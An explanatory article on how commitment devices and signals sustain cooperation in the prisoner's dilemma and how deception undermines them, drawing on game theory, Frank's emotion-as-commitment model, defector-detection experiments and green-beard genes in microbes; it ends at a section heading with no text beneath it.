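# Commitment devices and signals in cooperation between agents, and how deception defeats them

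## Why cooperation needs commitments and signals

Agents who would gain from working together can come to trust each other through commitment devices and signals. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a bird, a firm or a computer program. A commitment device makes an agent's cooperation credible by removing or penalising its option to defect later. A signal is a trait or act that changes what a partner believes about the sender's type or intentions. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), recalls that ancient enemies exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. The hostages were a commitment device because they gave each side something to lose by attacking. Drinking from the shared glass was a signal, since a host who drinks first has probably not poisoned the wine. A partner who means to cheat can also use such arrangements,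 by handing over a hostage it does not value or by faking goodwill, and much of the research concerns when this deception works.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the trust problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tried on two colleagues in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player receives R for mutual cooperation, T for defecting on a cooperator, S for cooperating with a defector and P for mutual defection. The values below come from *Emotions and courtship help bonded pairs cooperate* (Sadedin, Duéñez-Guzmán and Leibo, 2023), a simulation of animal pair bonds.

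| Payoff to the player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = −1 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 0 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. Defection is better either way, so two self-interested players both defect and earn 0, though each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. This can happen even if neither player is malicious or distrusts the other, because a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate still gains 2 by defecting.

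### Repetition, and what one mistake does to it

Partners who expect to meet again also have to consider that defecting now can lose them cooperation later. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Against Tit-for-Tat, constant cooperation earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ), while constant defection earns 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Constant defection therefore earns less whenever δ is above 0.4. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 in that round but loses 4 in the next, by getting −1 instead of 3, so there is no expected net gain once δ reaches 0.5. With these payoffs, two Tit-for-Tat players have no reason to stop cooperating as long as another round is at least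 as likely as not.

Tit-for-Tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, with 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving program code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat came first in about 63 per cent of the replays, and a more elaborate relative of it, submitted by Otto Borufsen, won about 31 per cent. The original victory was therefore not a fluke, but they also found that the field of entrants suited Tit-for-Tat unusually well. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, add that its success depends on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoff values. Repetition also doesn't guarantee cooperation. A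 population in which everybody always defects is in equilibrium too, as García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, and a lone cooperator in it gets a payoff of −1.

A more serious weakness is sensitivity to noise, meaning errors in perceiving a partner's action or carrying out one's own. Suppose Ann and Ben both use Tit-for-Tat. In round 2 both cooperate, but Ben mistakes Ann's move for a defection.

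| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperates (Ben perceives defection) | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | −1 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | −1 | 5 |

Ben retaliates for something that never happened, Ann retaliates for the retaliation, and the two go on taking turns. Each now averages 2 a round instead of 3. Only another error can end the cycle, and it may either restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, where they earn nothing. Over a long game the four possible outcomes become equally common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) gives the average as (R + P + S + T)/4, or 1.75 with the payoffs used here. This average is the same for any error rate above zero and below one half, although a smaller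 rate delays the decline.

The usual remedy is forgiveness. Generous Tit-for-Tat cooperates after a partner's defection with some probability g, but if g is too high, cheating becomes worthwhile. In a long game, a player who defects once against such a partner gains 2 and then loses 4 to retaliation with probability 1 − g, so a single defection breaks even at g = 0.5. Constant defection would earn 5g a round, which beats the 3 from mutual cooperation only if g is above 0.6. The lower limit applies, so a player can safely forgive at most half of all defections. The formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, taken from Per Molander's work, gives the same answer.

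How much noise cooperation can withstand depends on which strategies are available. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), any execution error removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation if players follow fixed rules that react only to the partner's last move. But *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports that, with a richer set of strategies, efficiency suffered in some games only when the minimum noise level reached about one in a hundred. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* argues for Tit-for-Two-Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. It beat Tit-for-Tat, which finished sixth of twenty-one, in an earlier tournament where every move had a 10 per cent chance of being altered. But Sadedin and colleagues note that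 the strategies that survive noise tend to be exploitable, and therefore unstable.

### Binding oneself

Repetition works through the threat of losing future cooperation, but a commitment device changes the present choice directly, so it can work between partners who will never meet again. In the classic account, *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In his example, a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can then only take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer is better off for having given up the option of paying more.

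That commitment works against the other party. Cooperation requires a commitment that an agent makes to its partner, which Schelling calls a promise. A promise is necessary whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. Schelling's example is the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money.

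The same reasoning solves the prisoner's dilemma. Let both players sign a contract under which a defector pays a penalty of 3.

| Payoff to the player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| Player defects | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the partner does, so both players earn 3 and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would have been enough, since defection gains at most 2. If only one player signs, however, that player cooperates while the other defects and earns 5. Schelling observes that when both must move at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises. If they can move in turn, one promise is enough, as long as the player who made it moves second.

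Penalties also fail when nobody can tell whether a player has defected. If a defection is detected with probability q, the expected penalty is 3q, which deters only if q is above two thirds. In Schelling's example, a man sells his vote in a secret election, and the buyer cannot check how the man voted. A commitment can also be cancelled by agreement. The house-seller might pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would leave the buyer free to pay more again.

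When no court or third party can enforce a bargain, Schelling suggests dividing it into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, each is tempted to let the other give first and then keep their own money. If they alternate small contributions instead, each can test the other's good faith while never risking more than one instalment.

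### Why a commitment must also be seen

A commitment that the partner does not know about achieves nothing. Schelling calls it a needless surrender of flexibility. Suppose an agent is willing to cooperate but can also decline the partnership and earn 1 alone. If it believes the partner will cooperate with probability p, joining is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, which exceeds 1 only when p is above one half. The agent will therefore turn away a partner it rates at p = 0.4, even if that partner has secretly bound itself and is certain to cooperate.

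Signals exist to raise p. A signed contract is a signal if the partner can read it, and a visible emotion or a gift too expensive for a cheat to give may be one too. The obvious first step is to say "I will cooperate". Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes as messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be verified.

Cheap talk is often informative. Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues who want to eat together and can choose among several equally good restaurants. When Susan says she is going to one of them, Roberto can believe her. Her statement is "self-signaling" because she would want him to believe it only if it were true, and "self-committing" because she will want to go there if he believes it.

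In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. A speaker who intends to cooperate wants her partner to believe the promise, because she then gets 3 instead of −1. A speaker who intends to defect wants to be believed even more, because she then gets 5 instead of 0. Both will make the same promise, so the listener learns nothing from it. Being believed also doesn't change what the speaker wants to do next, because defecting still gives her the higher payoff.

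Real people often keep promises even when there is no penalty for breaking them. In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) offered online workers either 5 cents outright or 15 cents with a promise to return 5 of them later, with no penalty for breaking the promise. Of the workers who typed "I promise" and took the 15 cents, 95 per cent returned the money, compared with 33 per cent in a group who could return money but had made no promise. Other participants guessed, on average, that 58 per cent of the promisers would pay. When the stakes were raised to $2 on offer and $1 to return, 89 per cent still kept their promise. In *Cooperating with machines*, letting players exchange cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation across three games, both between two people and between a person and a learning algorithm. *Exploring individual and organizational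 factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, also finds that communication generally helps cooperation, and that speech helps more than writing.

These results don't contradict Farrell and Rabin's argument, which assumes that players care only about the payoffs in the table. Many people evidently dislike breaking their word. If breaking it feels as bad to them as losing more than 2, a promise works on them exactly as the contractual penalty did. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing for moderate stakes often act as though they want to cooperate if the other player does. But a listener still has to tell such people from the rest, who lose nothing by making the same promise.

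### What counts as deception

Sadedin and colleagues describe deceit as an agent influencing its partner to see it as more cooperative than it is. This definition requires an effect on the partner's perception but not conscious intent, so it can cover animals and simple programs as well as people.

Deception can come before the game, as a promise the speaker does not mean to keep, or during play, as concealed defection, in which an agent defects while making its partner perceive cooperation. Open defection is not deception, because although the defector gets a payoff of 5, the partner sees what happened and can retaliate or leave. Errors are not deception either, whether the partner misreads an action (perceptual noise) or the agent does the opposite of what it meant to do (action noise). A partner may mistake an agent's defection for cooperation, but the agent has not deceived it if the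 agent did nothing to cause the mistake.

Against Tit-for-Tat, an open defector gets 5 once and then 0 for as long as it keeps defecting, whereas a concealed defector gets 5 every round while its partner keeps cooperating and loses 1 each time. Even if concealment lowers the defector's payoff each round, it beats honest cooperation as long as it does so by less than 2. Concealment depends on payoffs that arrive late or vary for other reasons, because a victim who could read its own payoffs exactly and at once would catch the cheat after one round. Noise also helps open defectors, because a partner who has learned to forgive accidents will forgive some deliberate defections too.

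### How evolutionary simulations work

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from evolutionary simulations, computer models in which strategies that earn more are copied more often, with random mutation. In a typical model, by Sadedin and colleagues, 500 agents each have inherited numbers that determine how they respond to the outcomes of the game. The agents pair up, play and accumulate payoffs. At each step about one in a hundred dies at random, and the program replaces it with a slightly mutated copy of another agent, favouring those with higher lifetime payoffs. After 100,000 steps the researchers measure how much cooperation there is and see which strategies remain. They repeat the whole run many times because chance can send a population either way. They can also switch off one feature at a time to find out which ones sustain cooperation. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism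 is enough to produce cooperation under stated assumptions, but not that any real species took that route. The outcome also depends on which strategies the modeller includes. García and Traulsen start with a population that can always cooperate, always defect or play Tit-for-Tat. When everybody is cooperating, Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same, so the number of unconditional cooperators drifts up by chance until defectors can invade. When the model instead includes every strategy that reacts to the partner's last move, the level of cooperation is modestly lower than with three strategies. Similarly, a model that contains no strategy for lying cannot test whether cooperation survives liars.

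## Emotions as commitment devices, and whether people can read them

A contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma only if somebody enforces it. In the 1980s the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer argued that emotions can serve the same purpose as enforcement. A person who would feel awful after cheating a partner has a reason not to defect even if nobody would find out. Such a person makes a good partner, and benefits from it if others can recognise the disposition and choose partners accordingly.

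### How a feeling can bind

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, uses blushing as an example. A blush may embarrass someone by revealing a lie, but a reputation as a blusher is a great advantage in situations that require trust. Economists usually take people's tastes as given, but Frank asked which tastes would serve people best and concluded that some of them bind people to acts that will later look unattractive.

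Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) applies the idea to a range of emotions. According to the summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), guilt restrains a person who has calculated that they would gain by cheating, and anger drives a person to punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* (Khan, 2025) gives the example of a spouse who stays faithful despite a short-term temptation because of love and the prospect of guilt. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Frank's story of two friends who are thinking of opening a restaurant, where one would cook and the other would keep the books. The cook could exaggerate the cost of the food and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts, so the business makes sense only if each believes that the other's conscience would prevent such cheating.

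Guilt over defecting on a cooperator works like a contractual penalty, as long as it feels worse than losing 2. Unlike the penalty, it applies only when the partner cooperates, so a guilt-prone player facing a defector would still rather defect and get 0 than cooperate and get −1. Two guilt-prone players will therefore cooperate only if each expects the other to, which means they still have to recognise each other.

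When the players move in turn, only the second needs to be bound, as with Schelling's promises. A second player without a conscience would answer cooperation with defection, so the first player defects and both earn 0. If the first player can see that the second would feel too guilty to do this, both cooperate and earn 3. The second player's conscience raises her payoff from 0 to 3, even though she passes up 5. Hirshleifer extended this kind of reasoning from promises to threats in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987).

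Hirshleifer's later article *The Affections and the Passions* (1993) separates stable goodwill or ill will toward particular people (the affections) from responses to what those people do (the passions). Either can induce a selfish partner to cooperate, but not always. His example of failure is King Lear, who gives his kingdom to two daughters and gets no kindness in return. Hirshleifer also argues that such emotions can survive evolution only if they bring the emotional person a material gain, not just a good feeling, because otherwise self-interested competitors will do better.

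This condition matters for a philosophical objection to Frank. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that his theory amounts to a version of "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's proposal that a rational person would adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it. The usual objection is that defecting still yields more when the time comes to act, so a rational person would drop the disposition. An emotion avoids part of this problem because it changes what the person wants at that moment. But natural selection acts on the 5 that a cheat actually earns, regardless of how bad cheating feels. A conscience can therefore survive only if it attracts enough good partners to make up for the missed chances to cheat.

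### Frank's signal model

Frank uses a model to work out when that will happen. In it, cooperators always cooperate, defectors always defect, and anybody can decline a partnership and earn 1 alone. If nobody can tell the two types apart and a share h are cooperators, a cooperator who pairs with a stranger earns 4h − 1 on average and a defector earns 5h, which is always more. Defectors multiply until cooperators make up less than half the population, at which point cooperators do better alone. If everybody could recognise the types at a glance, cooperators would pair with one another and earn 3, and defectors would find no victims and die out. Real societies contain both types, and Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* concludes from this that defectors can get away with preying on cooperators.

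They can do so because telling people apart takes effort. Suppose a cooperator can inspect potential partners until she finds another cooperator, and the effort lowers her payoff from 3 to 2. If she instead trusts the first stranger she meets, she earns 4h − 1 on average, where h is the share of cooperators. The two payoffs are equal when h is three quarters. If cooperators are more common than that, inspection isn't worth the effort, so they trust everybody and defectors gain ground. If cooperators are less common, they inspect, defectors can no longer exploit them, and the share of cooperators rises again. The population therefore settles at about three quarters cooperators. When inspection takes more effort, the share of defectors is higher. If inspection lowers the payoff by c, the balance is at h = 1 − c/4, until c reaches 2 and a cooperator does just as well alone.

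So far inspection has been infallible. In Frank's fuller model, each person gives off a signal, such as apparent warmth, and its strength varies within each type. Cooperators give a stronger signal on average, but the two ranges overlap, so an observer can only estimate the chance of facing a cooperator. If a share a of cooperators and a share b of defectors show the signal, the probability that a person who shows it is a cooperator is

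p = ha / (ha + (1 − h)b).

As before, a partnership is worth 4p − 1, and p must be above one half. Suppose half the population are cooperators, and 80 per cent of cooperators and 40 per cent of defectors show the signal. Out of 100 people, 40 cooperators and 20 defectors show it, so p is 40/60, or two thirds, and the partnership is worth about 1.67. If all 50 defectors learn to show the signal, p falls to 40/90, or four ninths, the partnership is worth only about 0.78, and trust fails. The 10 people without the signal would then all be cooperators, but defectors who noticed this could imitate them too.

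The table adds a case in which only 20 per cent of defectors show the signal. Under its assumptions, people who show the signal pair up at random if the partnership is worth more than 1, and everybody else stays alone.

| Defectors showing the signal | Chance that a person showing it is a cooperator | Value of the partnership to a cooperator | Average payoff, all cooperators | Average payoff, all defectors |
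|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1.96 | 1.60 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1.93 |
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the signal is reliable enough that a cooperator is right to trust it, but defectors still earn more on average, so their share will grow. In the top row, cooperators earn more, and their share rises until it reaches 80 per cent. At that point a stranger without the signal is as likely as not to be a cooperator, so there is no longer any reason to check for it. Defectors can then earn enough to persist, and the population again ends up mixed.

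### How well strangers predict each other

*The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, reports the best-known test of whether real people give off signals this good. Ninety-nine strangers, in groups of three, talked for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. They could make promises about the game, but nothing enforced those promises. Each person then played both of the others and predicted what they would do. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. The 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

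Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two earlier replications and three new ones, for a total of nearly 1,400 predictions. In all six, participants talked for 10 to 30 minutes before a game they knew was coming, so would-be defectors had a reason to appear cooperative. Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicted cooperation when facing a cooperator, divided by the odds when facing a defector. Guessing would give a ratio of 1. The combined ratio was 2.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

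The three new experiments gave odds ratios of 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00. The first, which showed no sign of accuracy, had the largest groups. The third was less anonymous than the others, and leaving it out lowers the combined odds ratio to 1.99. Participants predicted cooperation too often. The researchers excluded people who openly said they would defect, whose partners always predicted their defection, so the combined odds ratio reflects the harder cases.

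An odds ratio of 2.19 reflects a real but modest ability. If people trust 80 per cent of cooperators, they also trust about 65 per cent of defectors. By comparison, the signals in the top and middle rows of the table have odds ratios of 16 and 6. If half the population were cooperators, a trusted partner would be worth about 1.2 with a signal as weak as the measured one, only slightly more than staying alone. Defectors would average 2.1 and cooperators 1.2. So a short conversation can help somebody choose a partner, but under these payoffs it couldn't keep defectors from spreading. Longer acquaintance may help, but there is little evidence. The few pairs who already knew each other predicted perfectly in one replication, but such pairs did no better than chance in one of the new experiments.

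People did worse when they did not know that a game was coming. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three and only then learned about the prisoner's dilemma they would play. Each could keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, who would receive double. Afterwards the students earned $1 for each correct guess about what the others had done. They correctly guessed 109 of their partners' 206 decisions toward them, while chance predicted 108.1. Guessing "cooperate" every time would have been correct 136 times.

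The students seem to have expected others to act as they did themselves. About 87 per cent of the guesses matched the guesser's own decision toward the same person. Manson and colleagues also filmed the conversations and showed them to other students. Viewers who didn't yet know about the game were right 228 times out of 409, against 210 expected by chance, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Viewers who knew about it in advance did no better than chance. Four gestures that an earlier experiment had linked to selfish play (crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face) didn't predict who would defect either.

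People predict better when they talk knowing that a game is coming, even though defectors then have a motive to hide their plans, because the conversation gives them more evidence. They can ask for a promise, watch how the other person makes it, and concentrate on whether that person will cooperate. Manson and colleagues point out that this changes the task from detecting defectors to detecting liars. Many people keep promises that nothing enforces, so some of the accuracy in the announced games may come from what people said rather than from their faces.

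People may judge trustworthiness accurately from faces without detecting an inner disposition. Slepian and Ames (2016) collected 900 observations of trustworthy or untrustworthy behaviour and found that judgments based on people's faces predicted it. The explanation that best fitted their data was that people know how others expect them to behave and act accordingly, so someone with a trustworthy face may come to behave well because others expect it. This still helps a person choosing a partner, but the face would not be revealing a conscience, which Frank's theory requires it to do.

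### Why not simply fake the emotion?

In the middle row of the table, a defector who shows the signal earns 3.3 on average and one who doesn't earns 1, so natural selection should strongly favour defectors who can look sincere. Manson and colleagues note that making the signal harder for defectors to send only postpones the problem, because any mutation that lets them send it as easily as cooperators do will eventually spread. They also cite theoretical work in which unconditional defectors could invade a population even though its members felt guilt and could predict one another's behaviour.

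Frank replies that the emotion that motivates a person to cooperate also produces the expression, which is largely outside voluntary control. Few people can blush at will or stop themselves from blushing. A person who wants to look honest without being honest has to monitor every gesture and may still slip. Khan describes the resulting argument that being cooperative may be easier than keeping up the appearance of it. The link between emotion and expression can last only if the expression remains hard or impossible for defectors to copy, a condition that signalling theory makes precise.

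Experiments give this reply mixed support. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) reviews one in which players talked before a prisoner's dilemma while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers distinguished felt smiles, which tighten the muscle around the eyes, from contrived ones. People who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, as Frank would expect. But contrived smiles predicted cooperation too, so the information didn't depend on the supposedly involuntary part of the expression. Seeing a smile also didn't clearly make partners more cooperative. They may have doubted the smile, or believed it and seen a chance to exploit the person smiling.

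Anger is a clearer example of an expression that changes what other people do. In another experiment that Reed and DeScioli review, one player proposed how to split a dollar, and a second player could accept the offer or destroy the whole sum. Before making the offer, the proposer saw a written demand and a short video of the second player's face. When the demand was for 70 per cent, proposers offered more if the face was angry than if it was neutral. When the demand was for 50 per cent, which people often insist on anyway, the expression made no difference. Anger therefore seems to have made an otherwise doubtful threat believable. *Credible Threats* (2025) develops a similar theory, in which threats work through beliefs and emotions even where standard analysis predicts they will have no effect.

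But the angry player was an actress the researchers had trained to make the expression. Her video is evidence that people respond to anger, and that a skilled performer can get the benefit without being committed to anything. Some people may have a similar talent in everyday life. In the small-talk experiment, once Manson and colleagues adjusted for participants' own choices, participants expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a measure of callousness and manipulation. Yet those people were more likely than others to defect on partners who had often interrupted them or with whom they had found nothing in common.

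Such performers needn't destroy trust altogether. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an arms race between reading other people and deceiving them. Frank argued that people should invest more in scrutiny when cheats cause more harm, and by the same logic cheats should invest more in deception when cheating is more profitable. The race may end in a standoff, or one side may gain an advantage. Manson and colleagues suggest that it could produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. The combined odds ratio of 2.19 is consistent with that outcome, since people read one another better than chance but make many mistakes.

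Some game theorists think this approach is unnecessary. Binmore (2006) describes a "weary sense of déjà vu" whenever somebody revives the claim that people reliably signal their dispositions through involuntary expressions. He agrees with Thomas Hobbes that rational self-interest can explain most human cooperation. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation without any conscience, but they don't easily explain the small-talk experiment, in which strangers played a single game with confidential choices and two thirds of their decisions were to cooperate. The students may have behaved as though they would meet again, since they attended the same university.

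### Moral norms as public commitments

Khan's account relies less on faces. She starts from the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford's observation that people "externalise" some norms, meaning that they experience them as imposed from outside and binding on everyone, whatever their group. Young children already make a similar distinction. In one experiment she cites, 4- to 6-year-olds often conceded that grapes were yummy only "for some people", but they did not concede this about whether it was good for monkeys to help one another. Stanford argued that externalisation helps cooperators find each other, and Khan adds that it does so by turning moral talk into a commitment.

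She uses "commitment" to mean a signal, sent before an interaction, that makes carrying out an action relatively more profitable for the sender and also leads the receiver to expect it. In her example, Sandy tells Betty that it was terrible of Danny to leave his infant home alone. If the norm applies to everybody, it applies to Sandy, so Betty will think her a hypocrite if she later does the same, and may avoid dealing with her. Criticising Danny therefore gives Sandy more to lose by misbehaving herself, whether or not she meant it to.

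For this to work, people must punish hypocrisy more than the misdeed alone. Khan cites experiments by Jillian Jordan and colleagues in which participants thought worse of someone who condemned a misdeed and then committed it than of someone who only committed it. Participants were more lenient toward hypocrites who admitted to sometimes doing it themselves, which suggests that they objected to the false signal and not merely to weakness of will.

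A commitment is easier to recognise when the norm behind it applies to everyone. If Sandy complains that Danny missed the fortnightly ritual dance, she commits herself to attending only if Betty knows that Sandy belongs to the same tribe and has the same duty. If she complains that he stole all the bananas, Betty needs no such background. Betty also learns from this complaint that Sandy will hold her to the same standard. Khan thinks this clarity would have been particularly useful as groups grew and people increasingly dealt with strangers.

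Khan accepts that people can lie about their moral views, so she bases her account mainly on reputation. Exclusion can be a powerful penalty even when exposure is unlikely. Suppose a hypocrite gains 2 from a single defection but, if exposed, loses ten future partnerships, each worth 3 instead of the 1 she would earn alone. The hypocrite would then lose 20, so a one in ten chance of exposure is enough to cancel the gain. Khan expects this to keep deception rare enough for moral talk to remain informative, but not to eliminate it. She argues that guilt and shame have to supply more of the penalty in large societies, where news of a betrayal may never reach the next partner.

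Moral condemnation is also attractive to a careful cheat. Jordan and colleagues found that people thought better of someone who condemned another person's misdeed than of someone who simply said they didn't do such things. Concealed defectors can earn that extra trust with a single remark, and they are penalized for hypocrisy only if somebody finds out.

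## What keeps a signal of cooperation honest

Cooperators do better if they can recognise one another, but non-cooperators can also gain by copying any signal they use. An honest signal stays informative because those who lack the quality it indicates either cannot send it or do not gain from sending it. A signal that takes no effort or resources to send usually does not meet this condition, although it can work for a while.

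### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagined a population of constant defectors in which a mutant appears with a new signal, the "secret handshake". Sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff. The mutant cooperates with anybody who gives the same signal and defects on everybody else. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far, the defectors earn 0 against both one another and the mutants. If mutants make up a share x of the population and partners meet at random, each mutant earns 3x on average. That is more than 0 however rare the mutants are, so the handshake spreads until everybody cooperates.

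The next mutant is a mimic, which gives the handshake but always defects. Honest handshakers cooperate with mimics as readily as with each other, so the mimics always earn more, like the defectors in Frank's model when nobody can tell the types apart. The mimics take over, everybody defects again, and the handshake no longer carries information. Robson concluded that a population playing the one-shot game can reach the better outcome temporarily but not permanently. In the repeated game, cooperation can be stable once established, so the handshake only has to move the population out of mutual defection. Robson argued that this makes the evolution of cooperation ultimately inevitable in the repeated game.

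Even in the one-shot game, cooperation can return if somebody invents a new handshake that the mimics don't use. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) found that as mutations become extremely rare, the resulting cycle produces cooperation half the time on average, though in the journal version they claimed only "a positive fraction of the time". In their simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. It generally did better when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and cheating a cooperator had only a slightly higher payoff than cooperating with one. In some cases, however, raising the payoff to cheating increased cooperation.

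*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes how the population can also return to its starting point without a new signal, if giving the handshake slightly lowers an agent's payoff. Once the mimics have taken over, nobody gains anything from the handshake, so defectors who skip it do better than the mimics and displace them. The original handshake then falls out of use and can work again.

### Green beards

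Biologists have studied the same problem in genes. W. D. Hamilton argued in the 1960s that a gene could spread by causing altruism, meaning help that leaves the helper worse off, even among unrelated individuals. The gene would have to give its carriers a visible label, enable them to recognise it in others, and make them help those who have it. Richard Dawkins called this the green-beard effect, after an imaginary gene whose carriers grow green beards and help anyone else who has one.

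A mutant that has the label (the "green beard") but doesn't help others receives help without giving any. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that theorists therefore assume that one gene, or a few tightly linked genes, must produce both the label and the help. Many biologists thought this so unlikely that they expected green beards almost never to occur.

*The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky, 2024) documents cooperation and cheating in a soil amoeba. The amoebae live as single cells while food is abundant. When they starve, they gather into a structure in which about 80 per cent of the cells become spores and the rest die forming a stalk, which helps the spores disperse. A strain can cheat by making spores and leaving its partners to form the stalk. Two linked genes, both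 of which vary between strains, regulate this behaviour. The gene *tgrC1* produces a surface protein that serves as a label, and *tgrB1* produces a receptor that binds to a matching label.

Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues first mixed ordinary cells with an equal number of mutants whose receptor was always active. The mutants gathered in the regions that form the stalk, and the ordinary cells made about 24 per cent more spores than they would have made without the mutants. The researchers then disabled the receptor gene but left the label intact, which turned the cells into mimics. The mimics contributed little to the stalk and made seven times as many spores in the mixture as they did alone, while their partners' output fell by 24 per cent. The cheating stopped when the labels differed or the mutants had no label.

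These cheats can easily keep the label, but they do badly without victims. On their own, fewer than 3 per cent of them form spores, because the receptor that makes a cell altruistic is also necessary for its normal development. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues note that nobody has found these mutations in the natural strains sequenced so far. They suggest that natural selection eliminates the cheats whenever they have to develop without cooperators.

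Cheats that lack the signal can have trouble joining the cooperators. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (Wu and Han, 2026) describes a gene for a sticky surface protein that makes yeast cells clump together, which protects them from acid. Cells without the protein, the cheats, grow faster in normal conditions. Some got into the clumps, and their presence reduced the number of cooperators under acid stress. But when the two types started in equal numbers, cooperators made up more than 80 per cent of the cells in the clumps after 36 hours. When the cheats started as one cell in a hundred, acid stress made them rarer still. A cheat that faked the signal would have to be sticky without protecting its neighbours, which may be impossible if sticking together is what protects them.

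### When a cost protects honesty

A cost can also keep defectors from copying a signal, but only if it deters them more than it deters cooperators. In the earlier game, anybody can stay alone and earn 1. A cooperator who finds a cooperative partner earns 3, a gain of 2. A defector who finds one earns 5, a gain of 4. If cooperators accept only partners who first burn some money, the amount must be above 4 to deter defectors. But cooperators will refuse to burn more than 2, so no amount works if the loss is the same for everybody.

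A signal of cooperation can work if sending it lowers a defector's payoff more than a cooperator's. If it lowers a cooperator's payoff by 1 and a defector's by 5, only cooperators will send it. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types behave differently and an observer can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, both types behave the same way, so an observer can't use their behaviour to tell which type an agent is.

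Cooperators can also distinguish themselves from defectors if they gain more from being trusted. Suppose partners abandon a defector after one round but stay with a cooperator for three. The cooperator now gains 6 in total and the defector still gains 4, so burning 5 is worthwhile only for the cooperator.

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated a population in which any given signal cost every agent the same amount. The 1,800 agents could send any of 100 signals, with costs between 0 and 0.5. Each agent inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a list of the signals it would cooperate with. In the prisoner's dilemma, high-cost signals spread when they attracted enough cooperation to cover their cost. They then attracted exploiters and lost their value, and new signals replaced them. Cooperation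 never disappeared, but defection was more common, and in most encounters one agent exploited the other. In a game where agents gain more by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting, almost all of them cooperated and the population settled on a few low-cost signals.

*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* reports a simulation of microbes in which giving off a signal reduced the fitness of liars but not of cooperators. Liars survived only when signalling and responding both reduced fitness very little, and even then their presence was almost negligible.

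### The dispute over the handicap principle

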